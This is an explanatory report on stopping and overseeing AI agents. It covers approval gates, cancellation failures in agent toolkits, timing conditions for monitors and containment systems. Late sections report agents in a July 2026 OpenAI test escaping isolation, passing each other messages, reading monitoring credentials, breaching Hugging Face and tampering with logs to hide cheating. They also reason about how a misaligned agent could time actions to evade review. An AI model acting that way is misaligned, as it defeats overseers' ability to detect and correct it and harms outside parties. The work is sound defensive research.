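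A placeholder works only if the agent can refer to a result without knowing what it is. If the agent asks an engineer which server to restart, it needs the answer itself. While it waits, it could guess the answer and prepare the next steps. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) permits this only for steps that have no side effects, steps that a corrected run would overwrite, and steps whose effects the system can hold back and discard. A wrong guess then wastes computing time but sends nothing out.

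If guessing the answer is not practical, the system has to split the task at the question. A reviewer releases the question, and the system holds the rest of the work for a later review. Whoever does that review also needs the record of the first part, or they could miss a harm that spans both parts.

### What a long task ties up

In Atomix, an agent that hangs can delay everyone else who needs the same resource until the surrounding software stops waiting for it. Mraz and colleagues expect agent transactions to run for minutes or hours. They suggest that outside services accept provisional changes and cancel them automatically after a time limit, but leave open how to set the limit without cancelling legitimate long tasks.

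Cordon works on a copy and takes locks only when it applies the changes, so colleagues can keep using the real files until then. But its prototype copies the workspace before each command, so commands start more slowly in a large project.

Holding a task for review can make its results inconsistent, even if nothing is locked. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) describes an agent that assesses a supplier and then pauses for approval. During the pause, colleagues publish a stricter policy, rebuild the search index and change the meaning of a risk score. When the agent resumes, it may combine old findings with new ones that follow different rules, even though every call succeeds.

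Mozafari examined 100 popular projects built with LangGraph, a toolkit for long-running agents. Of the 54 that could save and resume their work, 4 (7.4%) mixed saved work with resources that might have changed in the meantime. This shows that the problem can arise but does not establish whether it occurred in any of these projects.

Mozafari's remedy lets an application keep the versions that were in use when the task began. This keeps the evidence consistent if applied to a search index or a scoring method, but it could be a mistake for a safety policy, since the company presumably made the policy stricter for a reason. Cordon applies the policy in force at the time of release. A system could keep the old index for the agent's analysis and use the new policy for the final check.

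### How much can a reviewer read?

When a whole task is held for review, the reviewer gets one large bundle instead of many small requests. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, recommends a standard bundle containing the proposed change, the conditions it relies on, the checks already completed, a plan to try the change on a small scale first, the conditions for reversing it, and links to the evidence. The survey adds that such a bundle does not by itself ensure a good approval decision.

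Cordon reduces how much a person has to read by applying its rules to the whole task and asking the person only about the action that needs permission. In the outage example, that action would be the Slack message. The person would still need to see the message's link back to the log, because the message may look innocent without it.

GitHub's specification describes manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. It relies mainly on automatic checks, and authors can turn on a preview that shows the results without making any changes. But GitHub warns that large code changes can make its threat detection time out, and suggests allowing more time, making smaller changes, setting a size limit or shortening the content before analysis. Shortening the content is the riskiest option, because the system could then release code that the model never examined.

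### A release that stops halfway

Cordon applies file changes and sends messages separately. It may save the note on fixing the outage but fail to message the engineers if Slack is down. The outbox shows which of the two happened, so someone can complete the other.

After a crash, Cordon keeps unsent messages pending and cancelled ones cancelled. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. If the crash interrupted a command, a person has to review the task, because Cordon cannot determine how much of the command ran.

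Atomix also keeps a list of the effects that have gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it by crashing its process 50 times at each of four points around a single effect. No effect happened twice, but in the 100 trials where the crash came before the effect, the effect never happened. An operator therefore has to check for missing messages as well as duplicates. The tests covered one process on one machine, and the researchers do not claim the same result for a system spread over several machines.

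According to Mraz and colleagues, the full solution depends on the outside services. A service would have to accept an identifier for the whole task, keep the task's changes provisional until confirmation, and reverse all of them on request.

### A valid release can still be a bad idea

Neither Atomix nor Cordon checks whether a task is wise unless a validator is added to do so. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 changes that were complete and in the right order but broke the application's rules. Atomix committed all 22, but committed none after they added a check of those rules before release. Cordon would stop a deletion that exceeds its limit on the number of files, but it has no general way to detect that an agent is deleting the wrong file. Both systems could hold the supplier payment correctly and then release it to the wrong account, because neither compares account numbers with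 the supplier file by default.

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, build their system around such a validator. The system treats everything a model produces as a proposal and checks it against fixed rules before committing it. It then releases outside effects through an outbox. In their example, a father's flight to Boston is delayed on Thanksgiving and an agent reschedules the family's driving. The new plan assumes afternoon traffic for a trip that now falls in rush hour, and leaves out the grandmother's pickup. The system rejects both mistakes because its rules include travel times and forbid dropping a commitment without a record.

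In trials with four language models, the system checked 80 proposals and committed none that broke its rules. Of the 40 that the models made partway through a task, it accepted 24 and rejected 16. Chang and Geng say their guarantees hold only for the declared rules. If nobody had entered the grandmother's pickup as a commitment, the system could have accepted a plan that left her stranded.

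## Does stopping an agent stop its actions?

A person supervising an agent can reject an action at an approval prompt, press Stop, or set a time limit in advance. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design rules published in November 2026, reports that the logs of one person's desktop agent contained 320 completed turns and 40 that the person had stopped. But Khan found in July that six widely used toolkits for building agents each let actions take effect during or after at least one kind of stop.

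### What an operator expects

Khan sets out the usual expectation in four clauses. A "gated" action is one that the operator wants held until somebody decides.

- **Approval:** While the run waits for a decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- **Rejection:** A rejected action never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** When the run resumes, each action still takes effect at most once.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** Once the caller sees that the run has stopped, nothing more from it takes effect.

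All four clauses apply at the commit point, so an agent may keep computing after a stop as long as nothing reaches the outside world. They do not require anyone to make a decision or the system to undo what has already happened.

No toolkit promises all this in a formal specification. Khan infers it from the controls' names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", and the graph is the whole workflow. The developers could reply that they never meant a pause to halt the other branches. Some of these failures would then be more a misunderstanding of a feature than a bug in it, although the operator whose rejection came too late would be no better off.

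### Actions that slip through an approval pause

Suppose the accounts agent, in one step, asks the finance manager to approve the supplier payment and emails the supplier to say that the money is on its way. The toolkit runs these as parallel branches. The approval request suspends only its own branch, so the other branch still sends the email. If the manager then rejects the payment, the agent has already told the supplier to expect it.

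Khan tested for this with small programs that use no language model and record exactly when each effect happens. The parallel action took effect during the pause in all five toolkits that can ask for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run. A faster answer from the manager would not have prevented the action, because the toolkit finished the whole step before it returned control to any program that could deliver her answer.

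In LangGraph, whether an action waits for approval depends on where the developer places the approval request. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions in the same step as the request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch did, and neither did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by placing every action that should wait after the approval request, but first has to know that the pause does not cover other actions in the same step.

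### Actions that happen twice

LangGraph resumes a paused run by restarting the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step sends an email and then asks for approval, granting approval causes it to send a second email. LangGraph documents this behaviour, which occurs in both its Python and JavaScript versions. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK save the completed work and did not repeat the action.

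Crashes can cause the same problem less predictably. Khan reported a LangGraph fault in which the system saves a finished task's results and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the finished step and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated effect. A developer who tests recovery on only one machine could easily miss the fault.

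### Work that outlives the run

When a tool has to wait for something, such as a bank's reply, the toolkit often runs it on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that lets the rest of the program continue. Cancelling the run ends the code that was waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running, so a payment can still go out just after the manager sees the run marked "cancelled".

This happened in all five Python toolkits. In three of them, Khan also tried the same tool written as asynchronous code, which regularly returns control to the toolkit, and it stopped cleanly. The JavaScript version of LangGraph could not stop even asynchronous code. Whether the Stop button works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote the tool, which the person pressing the button cannot see.

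A timeout can fail in the same way, because it may end the wait for a response without stopping the action. If the payment tool has a five-second limit and the bank accepts the payment after eight seconds, the tool reports a timeout before the payment goes through. The agent may then try again and pay twice.

| Toolkit | Parallel action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resuming | Late action after cancellation | Late action after a timeout |
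|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No; it rejects time limits on tools it cannot interrupt |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | The timeout error appears only after the action has finished |

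The differences in the last column show that the failure is avoidable. OpenAI's toolkit prevents developers from attaching its built-in time limit to a tool that cannot support it, so they learn of the problem before the agent runs.

Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that developers often recommend for this kind of reliability. It did not repeat completed actions, even when Khan forced it to replay the whole history. But a parallel action still took effect during an approval pause, and a tool stopped on cancellation only if it regularly reported back to the engine. Both results are consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and does not suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

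*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* adds evidence from a finished application, Crewroom, a desktop harness that the catalogue's author built. In a mode that runs a single task without a chat window, the author pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect. In a single trial with a three-second limit, the harness reported a timeout, but the command again finished. These were test commands on one machine, and the author was still fixing the faults when the catalogue came out.

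### How often does this happen?

The tests so far show that the failures exist, but not how often they occur. For the approval pause, that depends on how often a model requests a consequential action in the same turn as something else.

Khan gave several models ten tasks, 100 times each, with prompts that did not mention doing things in parallel. GPT-4o combined the consequential action with a harmless one in 14% of the runs in which it requested the consequential action. The rate was 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while DeepSeek V4-flash never combined the two. The rates varied widely between tasks, and on one clean-up task GPT-4o combined them in 75% of runs.

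Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks most likely to trigger the failure.

| Model | Actions that took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 runs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

The total of about 18% measures how often the models combined the approval call with the action call, on tasks chosen because they bring out this behavior. Khan's test workflow put the action beside the approval request, so the action went ahead without approval every time a model combined the calls. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and they may behave differently.

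The habit was much rarer on ordinary work. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on $\tau$-bench, the customer-service benchmark, using GPT-4o and Claude. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. Of the 71 turns that included a change needing approval, none combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two changes at once in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

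An agent can lose this caution when a task calls for independent actions. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two such actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. In the benchmark, 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need two or more changes.

Khan also found 13 public reports of such failures from users in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern steps that ran again on resuming, two concern runs that ignored a cancellation, and five concern approval pauses in parallel branches. None of the users who filed the last five reported an action taking effect while somebody was deciding. Users might not notice this failure, since they would see the action and their own rejection and perhaps blame the tool. So far, the evidence for it comes from Khan's tests. Nobody knows how many runs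 the 13 reports came from, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

### A gate outside the toolkit

Khan argues that when an approval request and another action share a step, a toolkit can only make the other action wait, let it through, or have a separate component decide on each action at the moment it would take effect. Waiting gives up the speed of running branches in parallel. Khan's SoundGate is such a separate component, a small program outside the toolkit that must approve every tool action before it runs.

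Each request names the run and carries an idempotency key for the action. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The cancellation check comes first so that any request from a worker thread that wakes up after the run is cancelled is refused. In the supplier example, the email would wait at the gate during the manager's pause if the developer had marked it as needing approval. Other branches could keep reading files and querying databases meanwhile, because the gate holds individual actions rather than the whole run.

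If the software creates a new key for every attempt, the gate cannot recognise a repeat, and the agent may pay twice. If two different payments share a key, the gate blocks the second, which is inconvenient but visible. SoundGate also ties each decision to the key, so an approval covers the amount and account number only if the developer builds the key from them or checks them separately.

SoundGate cannot call back an action it has released. Suppose it releases the payment at second 21, the manager cancels at 21.5, and the bank accepts at 22. The payment takes effect after the stop, and Khan acknowledges that the gate cannot stop a request already on its way. Strictly, the gate satisfies the fourth clause only for actions it has not yet released.

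A held action waits until somebody answers, and could wait forever. Khan's remedy is a small separate program that rejects the action after a set time. In a test with a half-second limit, the action stayed rejected even when a valid approval arrived later.

### What the gate costs and what the proofs cover

Khan reran the failing tests with SoundGate, which blocked every failure in all six toolkits and still released the approved actions. In the 1,200 live runs, the number of actions that slipped through fell from 215 to zero.

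The gate adds little delay. A request takes about 0.05 milliseconds if the gate keeps its records in memory, and roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds if it saves each decision to disk before answering. In 20 customer-service episodes with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes, typically adding 1.1 milliseconds per change to episodes that lasted more than half a minute. The agent's success differed between the runs with and without the gate in eight of the 20 episodes. Khan attributes this to randomness in the models, since the agent did better with the gate in three of those eight, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small effect on task success.

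The Python code that connects a tool to the gate is 22 lines long. In a real product, finding every tool that needs this code is more work, because the gate is only reliable if every action passes through it. Blocking every network destination except the gate catches forgotten tools, and this worked with all five Python toolkits. But a tool that writes to a shared folder, where another program acts on the files, needs a separate restriction on file access.

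Khan also used software to check the gate's decision rules mathematically. One proof covers requests that arrive one at a time. A model checker explored every order in which requests from a few runs could interleave, covering about 75 million distinct states in the largest case. A further proof extends the result to any number of runs and actions. All of these results apply to a model of the program. Khan tested whether the real code matches the model by running the two side by side for 12 million operations, and found no disagreement. This is strong testing, but it is not a proof about the code itself.

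The effort revealed two bugs that earlier tests had missed, even though the rules fit in five lines. In one, an agent could resubmit a held action, now marked as needing no approval. The gate released it but kept the original on its waiting list, so a later approval would have released the action again.

Connected tools have to fail closed if the gate goes down. After a restart, a gate that saves its records still has a record of what it released and which runs were cancelled. It loses undecided requests, so the agent has to submit those again.

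### What protocols say about cancellation

A tool often runs on somebody else's server, where the harness can only send a request to stop it. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop the work and send no reply. It may ignore the cancellation if the work has already finished or if "the request cannot be cancelled". The harness should ignore any reply that arrives after it sends the cancellation.

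Together, these rules can leave the harness with no record that an action was completed. If the manager cancels the supplier payment just after the bank has accepted it, the server may still send the confirmation, but the harness is supposed to ignore it, so nothing in the agent's record shows that the money has gone. A harness for consequential actions would do better to log such a reply, even if it never passes it to the model.

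The Model Context Protocol has stricter rules for timeouts than some of the toolkits do. When a request times out, the sender should cancel it as well as stop waiting for it. For connections over the web, a server must also treat a disconnection as a cancellation, so a dropped connection can interrupt a payment that nobody wanted to stop.

A separate extension, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as new in the July 2026 specification, covers longer jobs. The server immediately returns an identifier, and the harness checks the job's status later. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation but adds that the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The job may continue after the acknowledgement and even end as completed. The harness may delete its record of the job as soon as it sends the cancellation. That is reasonable for a report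 nobody needs any more, but for a payment or a database change, the harness should keep checking until the job reaches a final state.

The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for communication with agents, also lets the receiver decide whether to cancel, but differs in requiring the receiver to answer the original request either way. If the work has already finished, or the receiver chooses not to stop it, the receiver returns the ordinary result, so the caller learns what happened.

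These permissive rules are hard to avoid, because a server that has passed a payment to a bank cannot guarantee that the payment will be stopped. Requiring that guarantee in the protocol would only produce false guarantees. An operator who needs a dependable stop therefore has to hold the action before the request is sent, as SoundGate does.

### What a stop should tell people and the model

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes five rules for a stop. No new tool call or model request may start. Open approval requests must be withdrawn, so that a late click on "Allow" does nothing. Helper agents must stop too, and report who stopped them. The model must later receive only true statements about what happened, and the program must exit properly. Crewroom passed its tests for the first three rules but broke the other two in the Ctrl-C trials. It reported a command as aborted when the command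 went on to finish, and then exited with the code for success.

The rule about true statements affects what the agent does next. An agent that treats a command as unfinished may run it again. The catalogue also warns of a harness that closes an approval request because somebody pressed Stop, then reports to the model that a person refused the action. The model may then avoid an action that nobody objected to. The catalogue recommends separate messages for an action that did not run, one that did not finish, and one whose approval request closed without a refusal.

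Sometimes the harness cannot determine which of these is true. For crashes, the catalogue requires the harness to record an action before starting it. If there is no recorded result after the restart, the harness should tell the model that the outcome is unknown and that it must check before repeating the action. Crewroom did this correctly in all three trials in which the author killed the program during a command. The same message would suit a cancelled payment if the server never replied.

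## Which checks can safely run after the action?

A gate like SoundGate makes risky actions wait for a decision. Making every action wait would slow an agent down, so many operators let some actions run and have a monitor review them later. Whether that is safe depends mainly on whether the monitor and the people who respond to it can act while the effect can still be stopped or undone.

### What a monitor can enforce

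In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. The monitor knows what the program has done and what it is about to do, but not what it will do later. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run breaks at some definite point and cannot repair afterwards. Let $P$ be the set of permitted runs, $\sigma$ a run, and $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ steps. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

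$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma_i\,\tau \notin P.$$

In words, every run that the rule forbids reaches a point after which no continuation $\tau$ can make it acceptable. "Never send a message after reading a secret file" is such a rule, and the monitor has to halt the program before it sends the message. "Every customer who pays gets the service" doesn't qualify because the service could always arrive later, so there is no step at which the monitor should halt the program.

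A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, because it cannot always stop what breaks the rule. Schneider's example is a rule that limits how long anyone may wait for a resource, which a monitor cannot enforce because time keeps passing even if it halts the program. Basin, Jugé and colleagues generalised this in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. If an action it can only observe breaks a rule, the monitor can detect the violation but not prevent it.

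A monitor can control an agent's action until it commits, and can only observe it afterwards. A supplier payment commits when the bank accepts it. A monitor that reads the transcript half an hour later can therefore enforce "make no more payments once a wrong one has been found", but not "never pay an account that is missing from the supplier file".

A monitor can also hold an action back instead of halting the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that let the program continue as if the held action had happened, then release the action once it proves acceptable. Suppose a company requires a receipt for every change to its ledger. If a change arrives before its receipt, a monitor that can only halt the program has to refuse it, while one that can hold actions keeps the change until the receipt arrives and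 then releases both. As with any held request, this fails if the program needs a real response from outside.

### The timing condition

Suppose a check correctly identifies a harmful action. Whether that helps depends on four times, starting when the agent proposes the action:

- $c$ is the time until the effect commits.
- $w$ is the length of the reversal window after that.
- $d$ is the time until the check returns its verdict.
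- $r$ is the time from the verdict until a person or program has stopped or reversed the effect.

The system prevents the harm if $d + r < c$. It recovers from the harm if the reaction comes after the commit point but $d + r < c + w$. Otherwise it only detects the harm.

A blocking check delays the commit point $c$ until after the verdict, so it can prevent harm however slow it is. An asynchronous check leaves $c$ unchanged, usually at about a second, so whether it can prevent harm depends almost entirely on $w$, the time available to undo the effect. If the effect is irreversible, $w$ is zero, and the check can prevent harm only if it happens to finish before $c$.

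Harm can also begin while the reversal window is still open. A rental company may be able to restore a database up to 48 hours after it is deleted, but customers can't collect their cars until it does. If the company cannot tolerate that, it has to react before the harm starts, which may be long before the window closes.

Security specialists have used a similar condition since the 1990s, when *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) proposed measuring network defences in time. Schwartau writes it as $P > D + R$, where $P$ is how long the protection lasts, $D$ is the detection time and $R$ is the reaction time. If the protection might fail at once, $P$ is zero and the system is exposed for $D + R$. In one of Schwartau's examples, software detects an intruder in 10 seconds, the alert takes 2 minutes to reach someone, that person needs 5 minutes to get to a computer, and the repair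 takes 2 more, which gives the intruder 9 minutes and 10 seconds. The script in the accident with 48,000 files could have finished five times in that period.

A response can fail even when detection is immediate. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who told ground control in February 2014 that he had hijacked his own flight and was heading for Geneva. The plane landed at 6:02 a.m. without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

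Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real values of these times in a public database of security breaches. The 150 hacking and malware cases with an exact discovery time took 198 days on average to discover. Only five cases had an exact time for the theft of data, which ranged from two days to two months. Four of those also had a usable discovery time, and in all four the breach was discovered after the theft. The data are old and cover only breaches that became public, but they suggest an operator should measure its delays instead of assuming they are short.

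### The supplier payment, prevented, recovered and merely detected

In the supplier example, the bank accepts the payment one second after the agent requests it, and the transcript monitor raises its alarm about 30 minutes later. Suppose an employee then needs 10 minutes to read the alert and contact the bank. The bank's cancellation terms in this table are invented.

| Check and circumstances | Verdict plus reaction | Last chance to stop or undo | Result |
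|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check on the request | 1.5 seconds | The payment waits for the verdict | Prevented |
| Transcript monitor; the bank lets customers cancel within an hour | 40 minutes | 1 hour | Recovered |
| The same, but the alert arrives in the evening and nobody reads it until morning | About 15 hours | 1 hour | Merely detected |
| Transcript monitor; the bank offers no cancellation | 40 minutes | 1 second | Merely detected |

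Recovery is not as good as prevention. In the second row, the company gets its money back, but the supplier has already received an email confirming a payment that never arrived, so the company has to send a correction. Detection without recovery still lets the company stop further payments to the same account.

### What does it cost to block everything?

Blocking checks are much safer, but using them for every action can add hours of waiting. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each check takes 3 seconds. Blocking on every action adds 30,000 seconds of waiting a day, or about 8.3 hours. If 1% of the actions are irreversible and the company blocks only on those, the wait is 300 seconds, or 5 minutes.

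The 8.3 hours is the total for all agents. If 50 agents share the work equally, each waits 10 minutes a day, which many companies would accept. False alarms may matter more than the delay. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for an early version of auto mode, checking everything would wrongly block 40 actions a day. The calculation also omits the cost of running the monitor, and asynchronous review has that cost too. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

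The biggest omission is that whatever selects the irreversible 1% of actions will make mistakes. Suppose it misses 2% of the day's 100 irreversible actions and wrongly selects 1% of the other 9,900. The 99 unnecessary checks add 5 minutes of waiting a day, and two irreversible actions a day go unchecked, or about 730 a year. Most of those will be harmless, but unusual actions are probably both harder to classify and more likely to be harmful. It makes sense for the selection to err towards blocking, because doubling the number of checks adds so little waiting.

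### Stopping an error that has already spread

An alert that comes too late to stop the first harmful effects can still prevent later ones. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied this in systems where agents use each other's results. In one test, an assistant answered questions and switched a desk lamp according to a schedule with a wrong entry. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. By then, the error had reached 15 of 81 tasks and the assistant had sent 7 wrong lamp commands. Another 13 wrong commands could still be prevented, the first of which was due 7.6 seconds after the alert.

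Across seven other workflows, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable effects when the alert came, so cancelling pending commands would have achieved almost nothing. The other 75 would have come from work that had not started yet. Airlock, the researchers' system, therefore records which agent read what. After an alert, it uses this record to trace the faulty result to every task that used it, then blocks any actions those tasks could still take.

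It can do this in two ways. Full quarantine pauses every affected task. The more selective method looks for the cheapest set of restrictions that separates the error from every protected action, and it counts a restriction only if it can take effect in time. If $t$ is the present, $L$ the time needed to apply the restriction, and $t_e$ the earliest moment at which the harmful effect could commit, the restriction counts only if

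$$t + 0.05\text{ s} + L < t_e.$$

With the default $L$ of 0.4 seconds, there is time to block a lamp command due in 7.6 seconds, but a command due in 0.3 seconds will get through unless something faster is available. This is the timing condition applied to each effect separately after detection.

The estimate of $L$ is sometimes wrong. On the busiest machine, applying a restriction could take 2.3 seconds. Airlock therefore starts by holding back more than it needs to, waits until every machine has confirmed its restrictions and sent its records, and then releases the unnecessary holds.

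Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, Google's framework for communication between agents. A run is "clean" if no protected action based on the error took effect after the alert.

| Control | Clean runs, of 42 | Unaffected work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 | 94% |
| Cancel all agents | 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 | 83% |
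| Airlock, selective | 42 | 100% |

The difference between Airlock's two methods in these runs could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the error spread very fast. In that case, quarantine kept 54% of the unaffected work, while the selective method kept all of it. In another test, language model agents prepared meeting rooms from a calendar with a wrong booking. They took 135 wrong actions after the alert without containment, and none with either method. The assistant stopped answering questions under quarantine, but answered five out of six correctly under the selective method.

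The selective method protects only what the operator has listed. In the lamp test, replies to users were not on the list, so the assistant still gave about 33 answers based on the wrong schedule. Airlock also could not do anything about the lamp commands sent before the alert.

The researchers also triggered most of the alerts themselves, already knowing where the error was, so the results measure reaction and give little evidence about detection. Reaction was also much slower in a large system. With agents spread over 63 simulated sites, Airlock's records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. Airlock did detect that it was behind, and never reported the error as contained.

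### Three alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company's monitoring had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in.

| Alert | OpenAI's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a test; the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Agents kept control of an internal software server for another week |
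| 5 July: investigation after that server failed | OpenAI took the server offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |
| 19 July: unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and began removing the agents' access | The break-in was already over |

The agents had gained administrator access to the server on 26 June, so detection took about a day. That left 14 days before the first intrusion at Hugging Face. In the timing condition, $d$ was short enough but $r$ was too long. A faster monitor would not have changed the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

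That decision was harder to get right at the time than it now appears. The test was supposed to involve hacking, so scanning a network may have looked like part of it. Responders saw that the agents were leaving each other messages on the server, but according to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not understand what this meant. The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it still addressed the weaknesses the agents had used rather than the agents' search for more.

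On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had decided to stop it. OpenAI now aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible, but it was made in hindsight about a monitor improved since the incident, and the earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then paused the tests. Waiting for the break-in itself would have left too little time. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had posted working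 passwords and keys where other agents could use them. Those 26 minutes are less than the new target time for sending a notification.

### Holding effects back and running ahead

An operator can make time for a slow check without stopping the agent by holding each effect for a fixed period before releasing it. A hold of length $h$ moves the commit point from $c$ to $c + h$, so the review can prevent harm if $d + r < c + h$. For example, the company could hold supplier payments for an hour, since few invoices are so urgent that an hour matters. The monitor would finish after 30 minutes, and the employee would have another 30 to cancel the payment.

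Unlike a blocking check, a simple hold lets the payment through if no verdict arrives, for example because the monitor has crashed. The company can avoid this by requiring approval from the monitor before the payment goes out at the end of the hour. The hold then works as a slow blocking check on the payment, though the agent can do other work in the meantime.

The other way is to let the agent continue while each check runs, and discard the work if the monitor rejects the step. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each check takes 3 seconds. Waiting for every check adds 60 seconds. If the agent continues instead, it waits only 3 seconds, for the last check, before the system releases the results. If the monitor rejects 2% of steps and each rejection wastes 3 seconds of work, the expected waste is $20 \times 0.02 \times 3 = 1.2$ seconds, for a total delay of about 4 seconds.

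As with discarded branches, this works only if the abandoned work has sent nothing outside the system. It also wastes more work if the monitor is slow or rejects many steps, since the agent may have built a lot on a step that is later rejected.

### If the agent may be misaligned

As with race conditions, the average delay is a poor guide to safety when an agent can choose when to act, as a misaligned agent (one that pursues goals its operator did not intend) might. Suppose a monitor's delay varies evenly between 0 and 30 minutes depending on how long its queue is, and the company reacts instantly to an alert but can reverse an action only within 20 minutes. The company will recover from two thirds of accidents that happen at random times, but from none of the actions of an agent that acts only when the queue is longest.

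For such an agent, the condition has to hold in the worst case:

$$d_{\max} + r_{\max} < c_{\min} + w_{\min}.$$

Whether an action can still be undone when someone reads the alert often depends on whether a weekend intervenes. Schwartau mentions that an alert can take as long as 64 hours to reach anyone, from five o'clock on Friday to nine o'clock on Monday. Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, so a volume deleted on Friday evening would be gone on Sunday evening, before anyone had read the alert.

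The agent may also be able to change these times, for example by deleting backups or altering the transcript. Schneider assumes that the monitored program cannot interfere with the monitor, and Zhan and colleagues assume that agents do not try to evade Airlock. Operators have to make those assumptions true by keeping the monitor, its records and the backups outside the agent's permissions. They can also limit the backlog of unreviewed work by pausing the agent whenever the monitor falls too far behind.

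The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to worry that agents could tamper with checks that run after they act. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors rely on, and there was little sign that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on an investigation by the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, also describes attempts to tamper with logs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A designer therefore can't assume that agents are unable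 to reach the monitor, although reading a credential is not the same as using it to disable a monitor.

These findings concern records and credentials. The idea that an agent would wait for a quiet weekend to act is so far an inference about what a capable agent could do. It is still sensible to plan for the worst case where the effect is serious. A blocking check holds the action until the check is complete, so the agent gains nothing by choosing when to act. The check can still reach the wrong verdict.

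### Choosing between blocking and later review

Partnership on AI suggests deciding how much real-time checking an agent needs based on the stakes, whether its actions can be reversed, and what its design allows it to do. It classes payments, deletions and messages as irreversible. That is a good default, though a particular tool's actions may be reversible if it uses a hold or a soft deletion.

Later review is enough if the operator can undo the effect itself, the slowest review and reaction fit within the shortest reversal window, any harm in the meantime is tolerable, and the agent cannot interfere with the review or the recovery. If any of these conditions fails, the check should block the action or the system should hold the effect back. An operator that doesn't know its own delays has to measure them before applying this rule.

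| Action | Shortest time in which to undo or stop it | Slowest review and reaction | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment that the company can't cancel | None | 40 minutes | Blocking |
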